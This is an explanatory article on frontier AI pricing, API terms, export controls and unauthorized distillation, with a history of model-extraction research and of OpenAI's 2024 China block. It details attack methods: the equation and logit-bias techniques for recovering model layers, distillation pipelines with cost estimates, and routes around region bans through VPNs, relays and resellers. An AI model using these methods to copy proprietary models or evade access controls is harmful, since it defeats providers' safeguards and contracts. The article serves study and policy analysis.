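# Who may use frontier AI models: pricing, availability and API terms under export controls and unauthorized distillation

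## How hosted AI models are sold, copied and regulated

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers. Customers send it text over the internet and get text back, but they don't receive the model itself, which is a file of learned numbers called weights or parameters. OpenAI sells its GPT models this way, as Anthropic does with Claude and Google with Gemini. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot later withdraw access.

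Hosting lets a provider decide, day by day, who uses a model and for what, but gives it much less control over what people do with the answers. A competitor can collect enough answers to train another model, a technique known as distillation. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have distilled American models. The prices and customer terms of a few American companies have therefore become a matter of national policy.

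### What a provider sells, and on what conditions

Businesses usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Providers bill this use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens (what the customer sends), cached input tokens (repeated material that the provider has already processed) and output tokens (what the model writes). Output tokens cost the most. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

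Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 by subscription, where a person or team pays a flat fee to use the model in an app. Subscriptions can also be expensive. OpenAI's Pro plan was $200 a month in mid-2026, according to Gizmodo's *How Much Does It Really Cost to Use Claude Fable*. The remaining route is a cloud marketplace, where a company that already rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft adds the model to the same bill. Either the model's developer runs the service and the cloud company only collects the money, or the cloud company runs it and sets the price. As an example of the second arrangement, AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens if Amazon may process the request anywhere in the world and $55 if the work must stay in one region.

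Besides setting prices, a provider draws up a supported-region list, the countries from which people may use the service, and decides which customers in those countries are eligible. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract that governs its API, requires customers to cooperate when the company asks to verify their identity and what they are using the service for. Banks and cloud regulators call this kind of check know-your-customer.

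Eligibility can also depend on which of a model's abilities a customer wants to use. Anthropic runs Fable 5.2 behind classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers for danger. If a classifier flags a question on a topic such as biology, a weaker Claude model may answer it instead, which is called fallback. Security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programs that loosen these limits. These programs are a form of trusted access, in which a provider reserves a model, or its riskier abilities, for approved customers.

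Hosted models also have rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, and refers anyone who needs more to the sales team. The limits are a nuisance at worst for most customers, but they give someone who wants millions of answers quickly a reason to open many accounts.

A provider also decides how much of the model's reasoning to show. Current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, while they work out an answer. The provider can give the customer the whole trace, summarize it, encrypt it or withhold it. Customers like traces because they make errors easier to find. Traces are also unusually good training material because they contain the steps as well as the result.

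### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in 2015. Toner (2026) traced how its use has changed in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Developers originally used it in image and speech recognition to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one that was cheaper to run. Companies still do this with their own models. Google, for example, distills its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash series from larger Gemini models. But the word now often means simply prompting one model to produce text for training another.

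The work has four stages. The developer first chooses prompts that exercise a skill the student lacks, such as competition mathematics or fixing broken software. A script then sends the prompts to the teacher through the API and stores the responses. Next, the developer filters out wrong answers, duplicates and refusals. A program can do this where answers are checkable, for example by running code against its tests, and another model can score the rest. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student, which means training an existing model further on the remaining prompts and answers.

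In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a Chinese team can make one expensive query to an American model and reuse the answer in training for as long as it likes.

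Qwen2.5-72B was already a large and capable model before the distillation, as is typical. Distillation of this kind speeds up or replaces some phases of training, but as Toner told the senators, it cannot be used to steal an entire model. That would require the weights, a file that Toner said is several terabytes for the leading systems.

### Two training objectives, and why an API usually allows only one

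The older and newer kinds of distillation differ in what the student learns from. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write $p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$, given the prompt $x$ and the answer so far $y_{<t}$, and $p_\theta$ for the same quantity in a student with parameters $\theta$. The older method trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, by minimizing

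$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta) = \sum_t \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two models agree on every probability. The newer method needs nothing but an answer $y$ that the teacher has written. It adjusts the student to make that text as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing

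$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With unlimited answers sampled from the teacher, both objectives would lead to the same student, because the average of the second quantity would equal the average of the first plus a constant that the student's parameters do not affect. But the student learns more from each token under the first objective. Suppose the teacher gives one continuation a probability of 60%, another 30%, and spreads the rest over thousands of others. The first objective trains the student on all of these probabilities at once. The second trains it on a single sampled continuation, probably the 60% one, so the student would need many repeats of the same prompt to learn that the 30% one was also fairly likely.

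An API normally returns only text, so an outsider usually can't see the probabilities the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs have also returned probabilities, but only for a handful of the most likely tokens. Even full distributions would be awkward to use, because companies divide text into tokens differently and the two models' vocabularies would not line up. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, found no evidence that mass distillers were getting token-level probabilities or complete non-public reasoning traces.

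Filtering partly makes up for the loss. If the teacher solves a hard problem in three attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only those three, the student trains only on successful attempts. On problems of that type, this may be more useful than faithfully copying the teacher's average behavior.

Sokhansanj also described a use in which the teacher writes very little. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can come from a stronger model. The student attempts a problem several times, the teacher grades each attempt against a list of criteria, and training pushes up

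$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\, r_T(x, y) \,\right],$$

the average grade $r_T$ that the teacher gives to the student's own answers. According to TechInformed, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek in February 2026 of using Claude as a grader in this way. Hiding the reasoning trace does little to prevent it, since a bare number is enough. The requests are also hard to tell from honest business, because plenty of ordinary customers pay a model to mark text against a checklist.

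### What the answers cost

Suppose a developer wants one million exchanges with a teacher model, and each answer runs to 4,000 output tokens, for a total of 4 billion. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $100,000, or ten cents each.

Some list prices in late 2026 are above that figure and others are below it. The Claude prices below come from Anthropic, and those for OpenAI's newest models come from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

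| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 4 billion output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $160,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $160,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $80,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $40,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $40,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.50 | $2,000 |

Few bulk buyers need to pay these rates. Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait for batch processing, which suits someone building a dataset and reduces the Fable 5.2 bill to $80,000. OpenAI has also offered a half-price rate, charging $25 instead of $50 for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. A million prompts of 500 tokens each would add only $2,000 to the $80,000 bill for Opus 5.5.

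The number of tokens matters as much as the price per token. An answer that includes the model's working on a long programming task might run to 40,000 tokens, and a million such answers would cost $1 million at the illustrative rate. Providers have generally charged for reasoning traces as output even when they withhold them, so a distiller may be paying for text it never receives. Grading is cheaper because the long text is input. If Opus 5.5 marked a million student answers of 4,000 tokens and wrote 50 tokens about each, the input would cost $16,000 and the output $1,000.

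Selection can raise or lower the total cost. A developer who keeps one answer in four pays forty cents for each usable example, or $400,000 for a million. But choosing prompts carefully may make a million examples unnecessary. The 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project would have cost $500 at the illustrative rate if they had also run to 4,000 tokens each.

These figures exclude staff and the computing needed to train the student. But the answers are cheap compared with training a leading model, which Toner said costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies in February 2026 would cost only $1.6 million at ten cents each. A provider could raise its prices several times over and lose many honest customers before a well-funded rival gave up. Providers therefore have to rely mostly on restricting who may buy and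 what they may do with the answers, and on the law to back up those restrictions.

### Exporting an item and selling a service

Export controls are laws that require a government license to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers. The department also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations. Exports to these organizations need a license, which the department usually refuses. The regulations apply to "items", which include advanced chips and, in principle, files of model weights sent to servers abroad.

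An API call does not fit this picture, because the provider sells the use of a machine as a service, and the chips and weights stay in the data center. The provider sends an answer across the border, perhaps a few paragraphs of text or some code. If the answer contained controlled technical data, sending it might count as an export regardless of what produced it, but most answers contain no such data.

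Rented computing power raises the same difficulty. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argued for adding DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers to the Entity List, but conceded that a listing alone would not stop them from using advanced chips through cloud intermediaries or in data centers in Southeast Asia. Sanctions suit the problem better because they can forbid dealings with a named person or company, including services. The article therefore proposed a sanctions program as the next step. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill with its own sanctions.

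Anthropic's API terms require customers to obey export law and sanctions, and a separate clause requires them to follow the company's own supported-region policy. That policy can be stricter than the law. Anthropic can therefore exclude a country even when no statute requires it to, but it then has to enforce the exclusion itself.

### Which legal claims fit

Distillation itself is lawful and common. Elon Musk testified in the 2026 trial of his suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. Academic researchers also distill commercial models, and Toner noted that people largely accept this as long as the result is not a commercial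 competitor. Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher model's provider forbids it. The companies call this "adversarial" or "illicit" distillation, or a "distillation attack", but these terms describe a breach of their rules, not a legal offense. Like most commentators, Lee (2026) says in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that legality depends on how the developer got access to the teacher and on what contracts or statutes limited that access.

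Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. Anthropic forbids API customers to use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models or resell the Services", without its approval. It has a similar rule for consumer subscribers, and OpenAI also restricts the use of its output to develop competing models. Anthropic may suspend an account immediately if it reasonably believes that a violation has occurred.

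Damages are harder to get, because the same contract limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. It makes an exception for indemnities and excludes lost profits. Under a literal reading, a distiller who spent $100,000 on answers in that period would owe at most about that much in damages, though a court or arbitrator might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate fraud, and Anthropic could still seek an order to stop the distillation. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists this as one of the hurdles. A developer that buys a finished dataset from a middleman, for example, may never have accepted the provider's terms.

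Copyright is a poor basis for a claim against distillation. American law protects works with a human author, and Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* recounted that the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not amount to enough human contribution. A copyright claim by Anthropic would be odder still, because its contract assigns whatever rights it has in the answers to customers who keep to the terms, even though those customers may not train a rival model on them. Distillation also does not copy the provider's software. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compared it with reverse engineering, which American courts allowed in disputes over Sega and Sony game consoles because the engineers wanted to learn how the product functioned, not take its creative expression. Patents help no more, since a student model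 can learn from answers without using any patented method.

Lawyers disagree more about trade secrets. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the case for a claim, which is that a provider has spent billions on what its model has learned and has chosen to release it only through controlled access. A distiller would then be extracting something the owner had held back, unlike someone who takes apart a product bought in a shop. Toner raised a narrower possibility, that a developer who uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might be acquiring a secret by improper means.

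Sokhansanj objected that ordinary answers are hard to call secret because anyone with an account can see them. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes go ahead, but that case concerned a private database and alleged copying of code. Under current law, Sokhansanj seems to have the stronger argument about ordinary answers. The argument would be weaker for reasoning traces that a provider had deliberately hidden and a distiller had tricked the model into revealing.

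Fraud and unauthorized-access law concerns how copiers get access to a model. People who open accounts under false names, or return through a proxy after a ban, are deceiving the provider however they use the answers. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is generally not enough to violate the act, so it probably doesn't cover a customer who signs up honestly and then breaks the terms. Getting around a barrier can still violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. Sokhansanj considered this a more promising route against mass distillation than trade-secret law. However, the defendants would often be in China, where indictments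 under any statute would likely be difficult to enforce, according to Just Security's article.

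## 2016 to 2024: early copying experiments and the first country blocks

Computer scientists were copying hosted models years before governments took an interest. They started with models that were tiny by today's standards and that they had usually trained themselves. In 2023, students showed that they could imitate OpenAI's models, at least superficially, for a few hundred dollars. When OpenAI blocked Chinese developers from its API in mid-2024, it gave no reason, but outsiders suggested that it wanted to prevent copying, among other possible motives.

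### Exact copies of small models

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked the machine-learning services of Amazon and a smaller company, BigML. Both services trained models on data that customers uploaded, and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions. These models did narrow jobs, such as recognizing digits or rating borrowers.

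Along with each prediction, the services returned a confidence value, often to many decimal places. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the confidence $p$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta)}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $d$ numbers describing the input, and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $\beta$ are what the owner wants to keep secret. Rearranging gives

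$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

a linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns. An outsider who sends $d+1$ random inputs gets $d+1$ equations, which is almost always enough to solve for the whole model. Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions, do not yield to algebra. For those, the researchers used the confidence values to tell one path through the tree from another, and searched for the inputs at which the path changed.

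The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying a digit recognizer on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The slowest job was copying a BigML decision tree built from a survey about steak, which took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. BigML's minimum charge was $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, depending on the customer's plan, so even that copy would have cost about $20 or less.

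A service could make copying harder by returning less information. Returning only the predicted category left no equations to solve, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that a copier could still train a new model on the queries and answers, much as distillers do now. This took up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations, or 65,000 for a model like the digit recognizer. Rounding the confidence values to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack, and rounding to two or three only weakened it.

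Neural networks were harder to copy. When the service returned only categories, the researchers needed 108,200 queries on average, or 100 for each of the network's parameters, to get a copy that agreed with the original on about 99% of test inputs. They doubted that this would be cheaper than using the service honestly. At the same rate, a language model with seven billion parameters would take 700 billion queries. People who later copied language models therefore aimed only for a model that behaved like the original on the tasks they cared about.

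### Alpaca and the ban on competing models

That looser kind of copying was very cheap. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described how a Stanford team had taught LLaMA 7B, a small language model that Meta had just released to researchers, to follow instructions. The team started with 175 examples written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 instructions with answers in the same style. Generating them cost less than $500, or about a cent per example. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

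Five of the students who built Alpaca then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The test was weak because the students were judging their own model and the prompts favored everyday tasks such as writing emails. The team acknowledged that the evaluation was limited and reported that Alpaca made things up and got the capital of Tanzania wrong. The team soon took down the public demonstration, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but it had already published the data and the recipe. The price made the biggest impression. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known researcher on AI risk, saw it as a threat to companies like OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*.

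OpenAI already had a contractual defense. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to develop models that compete with OpenAI. The clause was therefore in force by March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. It concerned competition, and the Stanford team evidently thought an academic model was acceptable if nobody sold it. But the wording was open to dispute, because a free research model can still take customers from a paid one, and anyone who downloads the training data can use it for something else.

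Critics objected that OpenAI had trained its own models on text by millions of people, mostly without asking them, and was now forbidding others to train on its models' output. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles for training. The two situations differ legally because an API customer has accepted a contract and someone who reads a public web page usually hasn't, but this does little to answer the charge of unfairness. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who were themselves training models on ChatGPT's answers, asked whether open-source developers should continue "stealing", and put the word in quotation marks themselves.

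### What the imitations learned

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models like Alpaca were as good as they looked. The Berkeley researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT sessions, with 27,000 answers from an existing research collection and 10,000 from public Discord channels. They did not need OpenAI's API to build this dataset, so OpenAI's contract terms may not have covered their use of ChatGPT's answers.

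About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and programming, the models trained on the broad dataset did no better than before, and sometimes did worse. The researchers also built a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 short trivia questions and answers in the style of a test called Natural Questions. The scores on Natural Questions were as follows:

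| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

The broad dataset did transfer ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts again, it wrote a list in only 83% of cases. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake this style for accuracy. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a reinforcement learning technique was completely wrong, though it was laid out as confidently as ChatGPT's.

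Gudibande and colleagues argued that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to use knowledge it already contains, and that ChatGPT contained more. They advised open-source developers to build stronger base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

The results in the table are mixed, although the paper's title became common shorthand for the view that distillation doesn't work. With 6,000 well-chosen examples, the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 of the 11 points that separated it from ChatGPT. The paper also said that imitation could be very effective for a developer that already had a powerful base model, and noted that it had not tested reinforcement learning with the teacher's feedback. Chinese developers later had strong base models of their own and could target particular skills. In April 2026, Toner told senators that distillation clearly gave Chinese AI a boost, but was unlikely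 to be the main reason that Chinese companies kept up.

### A setting that leaked part of ChatGPT

Exact copying worked again in March 2024, but only for part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models through the ordinary API, with OpenAI's permission.

A language model ends by turning an internal list of $h$ numbers into one score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. Write $g(x)$ for the internal list that a prompt $x$ produces, and $W$ for the last layer, a table of $l \times h$ numbers. The scores are then

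$$z(x) = W\,g(x).$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the internal list. In the LLaMA models, the vocabulary size $l$ was 32,000 and the list length $h$ was between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of only $h$ basic patterns. If someone collects the scores for random prompts, each new list after the first $h$ will be a mixture of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives $h$, the width of the model, which is a clue to its total size. A standard matrix calculation then gives $W$, except for an $h \times h$ transformation that can't be determined from the scores.

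No provider showed customers the full scores. OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a "logit bias" to raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias $B$ to four unlikely tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside $R$, the token that the model would normally have preferred. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that came back, then

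$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Repeating this for other groups of four gave as many of the scores as the researchers needed, all relative to $R$.

Recovering the last layer of Ada, an older and smaller OpenAI model, cost $4, and recovering that of the larger Babbage cost $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time, the team measured only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

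Carlini and colleagues had warned the affected companies in December 2023, and both Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before the paper came out. OpenAI's change took effect on March 3, 2024, according to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities the API returned. The change broke both the subtraction described above and the developer's own program, which had used the bias to limit the reported probabilities to a few tokens of interest.

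The fix made the attack more expensive but still possible, since an attacker could slowly work out the scores by measuring how much bias it took to change the model's choice. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt back to them. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to it.

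Nobody has found a way to extend this method to a whole model, and the team that developed it didn't expect anyone to. The calculation can't get past the single nonlinear step between the last layer and the one before it. The team also wrote in the blog post that distilling a model generally wouldn't be more cost-effective than training one's own. Chinese companies apparently came to disagree. They could distill from text alone, without log-probabilities, so turning off a rarely used setting would not stop them.

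### Controls on chips, and a proposal for the cloud

Meanwhile, the American government was restricting the hardware. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also covered transactions meant to support supercomputers or chip factories. Officials cited military concerns and, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), specifically mentioned AI as a use for the chips.

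The restrictions on manufacturing equipment applied immediately, and those on chips applied from October 21. Nvidia responded by designing versions of its chips for China with slower connections between chips, which kept them under the limit. Commerce revised the rule in October 2023 to cover those versions.

The chip rules barely addressed foreign companies that rented computers in American data centers. On January 19, 2021, President Trump had directed Commerce to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders, mainly out of concern about hackers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the plan to foreign resellers and to customers who used American clouds to train large models (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

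Commerce published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on January 29, 2024. It would have required each cloud provider to run a customer identification program, report to Commerce on how the program worked, and tell the government about foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) pointed out that the proposal created no immediate obligations. The public had until April 29 to comment. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule. On his first day back, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, one of the proposal's two bases. The other, Trump's own 2021 order, did not depend on Biden's.

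The rule would have applied to companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software. It probably would not have covered ordinary API calls to someone else's model. But it gave AI companies an idea of what might come next, as did a May 2024 bill that would have let the government control exports of AI models themselves.

### OpenAI closes its API to China

OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, and users there had to disguise their location to open ChatGPT. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* described API access as inconsistent, with many developers able to call the API directly from Chinese internet addresses. Startups built products on the API, and some Chinese labs trained their own models on its answers.

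On the evening of June 24, 2024, some of these developers began to receive emails warning them that they were in an unsupported region. *Chinese AI firms woo OpenAI users as U.S. company plans API restrictions* (Baptista and Mo, 2024), published by Reuters, reported that OpenAI would take extra measures to block such traffic from July 9. The countries affected also included Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI was enforcing an existing policy. Its spokeswoman confirmed the plan, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) found no clear trigger for it. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had cut off at least five covert influence operations.

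GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that no government action had forced the move and that it was probably a precaution. Lu offered several possible motives, including fear of hackers, the prospect of regulation and the use of OpenAI's answers to improve Chinese models. To show how cheap copying could be, Lu cited the extraction of a model's last layer for less than $20. That was a poor example, since the attack yielded only one layer of an obsolete model and OpenAI had already made such attacks harder. Lu also acknowledged that there was little evidence of foreign adversaries using them. Copying is a plausible motive for the block, but the evidence is circumstantial.

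The block also affected people outside the unsupported countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who got a warning, tried to comply by blocking users from those places, and still couldn't tell which of several API keys was responsible. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the traffic was coming from China or Hong Kong. The apparent cause was a program that made about 5% of the developer's requests and ran on Cloudflare, which relays traffic through data centers around the world.

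### What stayed open

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sold the same models through its Azure cloud. On June 25, its official account on the Chinese app WeChat published instructions for moving from OpenAI's API to Azure. The company said eligible customers in China would keep their access, using models in data centers outside the country, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*. It made the same promise in Hong Kong, where it told the South China Morning Post that OpenAI "makes its own decisions".

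Applicants needed a work email address or details of their company, and customers told Lu that getting access was fairly easy. Some had used OpenAI's models on Azure to train their own models, which Microsoft said was against its terms. A Chinese company that wanted OpenAI's answers for training could therefore still buy them from a partner after losing its direct account in July. Microsoft restricted this access on October 21, 2024, when it ended the service for individuals in mainland China but kept it for businesses. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, quoted an email in which Microsoft attributed the change to "local regulatory requirements" and did not mention copying.

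Other developers used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country, or paid a third-party service to relay their requests. The relay services were generally cheaper than a VPN and a personal OpenAI account combined. Many developers had never called OpenAI directly from a Chinese address, and those who spoke to Lu said that little had changed except that the ban was now official.

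### The scramble for OpenAI's customers

Chinese companies had begun a price war a month before the emails went out. Fortune (2024) reported that in May, after ByteDance priced its models very low, Alibaba cut the price of some Qwen models by up to 97% and Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses. OpenAI's announcement gave them a group of customers to compete for. Dou (2024), in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*, counted nearly ten developers that quickly offered to help people switch.

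Baidu promised new customers as many free tokens for its Ernie 3.5 model as they had been using at OpenAI, on top of a package of 50 million. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024) reported that the offer ran for a month and included free fine-tuning, but TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024) said that Baidu still charged for further training. Zhipu, a Beijing startup, gave away 150 million tokens, and a rival called 01.AI advertised a half-price plan. Alibaba gave away 22 million tokens, which would have cost only $110 to $330 on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For most businesses, the work of rewriting and retesting their software would have mattered more than that saving.

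Investors liked the news, and shares in iFlytek, one of the companies offering discounts, closed 7.8% higher on June 26. Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the security company 360, said that OpenAI's departure would speed up the growth of China's own industry. Lu compared the departure with Google's withdrawal from China in 2010, after which Baidu's share of the search market rose from less than 60% to more than 70%. But developers had been putting up with unreliable connections and paying middlemen to reach OpenAI's models, which suggests that they did not yet think the Chinese models were as good.

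The block evidently did not stop researchers in China from getting answers from OpenAI's models. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team took its answers from o1, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, two months after the cutoff.

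## 2025: DeepSeek-R1, hidden reasoning and bans by ownership

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model built for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. US share prices fell sharply, and many commentators called the release a Sputnik moment, according to Just Security.

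R1's low cost was as surprising as its score. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the base model cost about $6 million and the reasoning training another $294,000, while rival models had probably cost tens of millions. DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800, a chip the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. Either a Chinese company had found a much cheaper way to build a reasoning model despite the chip controls, or it had taken part of one from OpenAI. American companies took the second possibility seriously. Over the next eight months, they tightened the rules on who could be a customer, and developers increasingly showed summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

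### DeepSeek's account of the training

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it posted in January and published in revised form in *Nature* in September. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model it had finished in December 2024. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, entirely by reinforcement learning, without showing it examples of reasoning from people or other models. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the model had put its working between the right markers.

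For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. If answer $i$ earned a reward $r_i$, its "advantage" was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

and training made answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the rest earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, teaches it nothing. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

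R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer as it began to check and revise its own work. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. R1's final AIME score was only about two points higher than R1-Zero's. If this account is accurate, most of R1's mathematical ability came from a stage that needed no teacher model.

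### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation and was "reviewing" indications about DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence". *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give details when asked for that evidence. Microsoft was also investigating. Just Security reported that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

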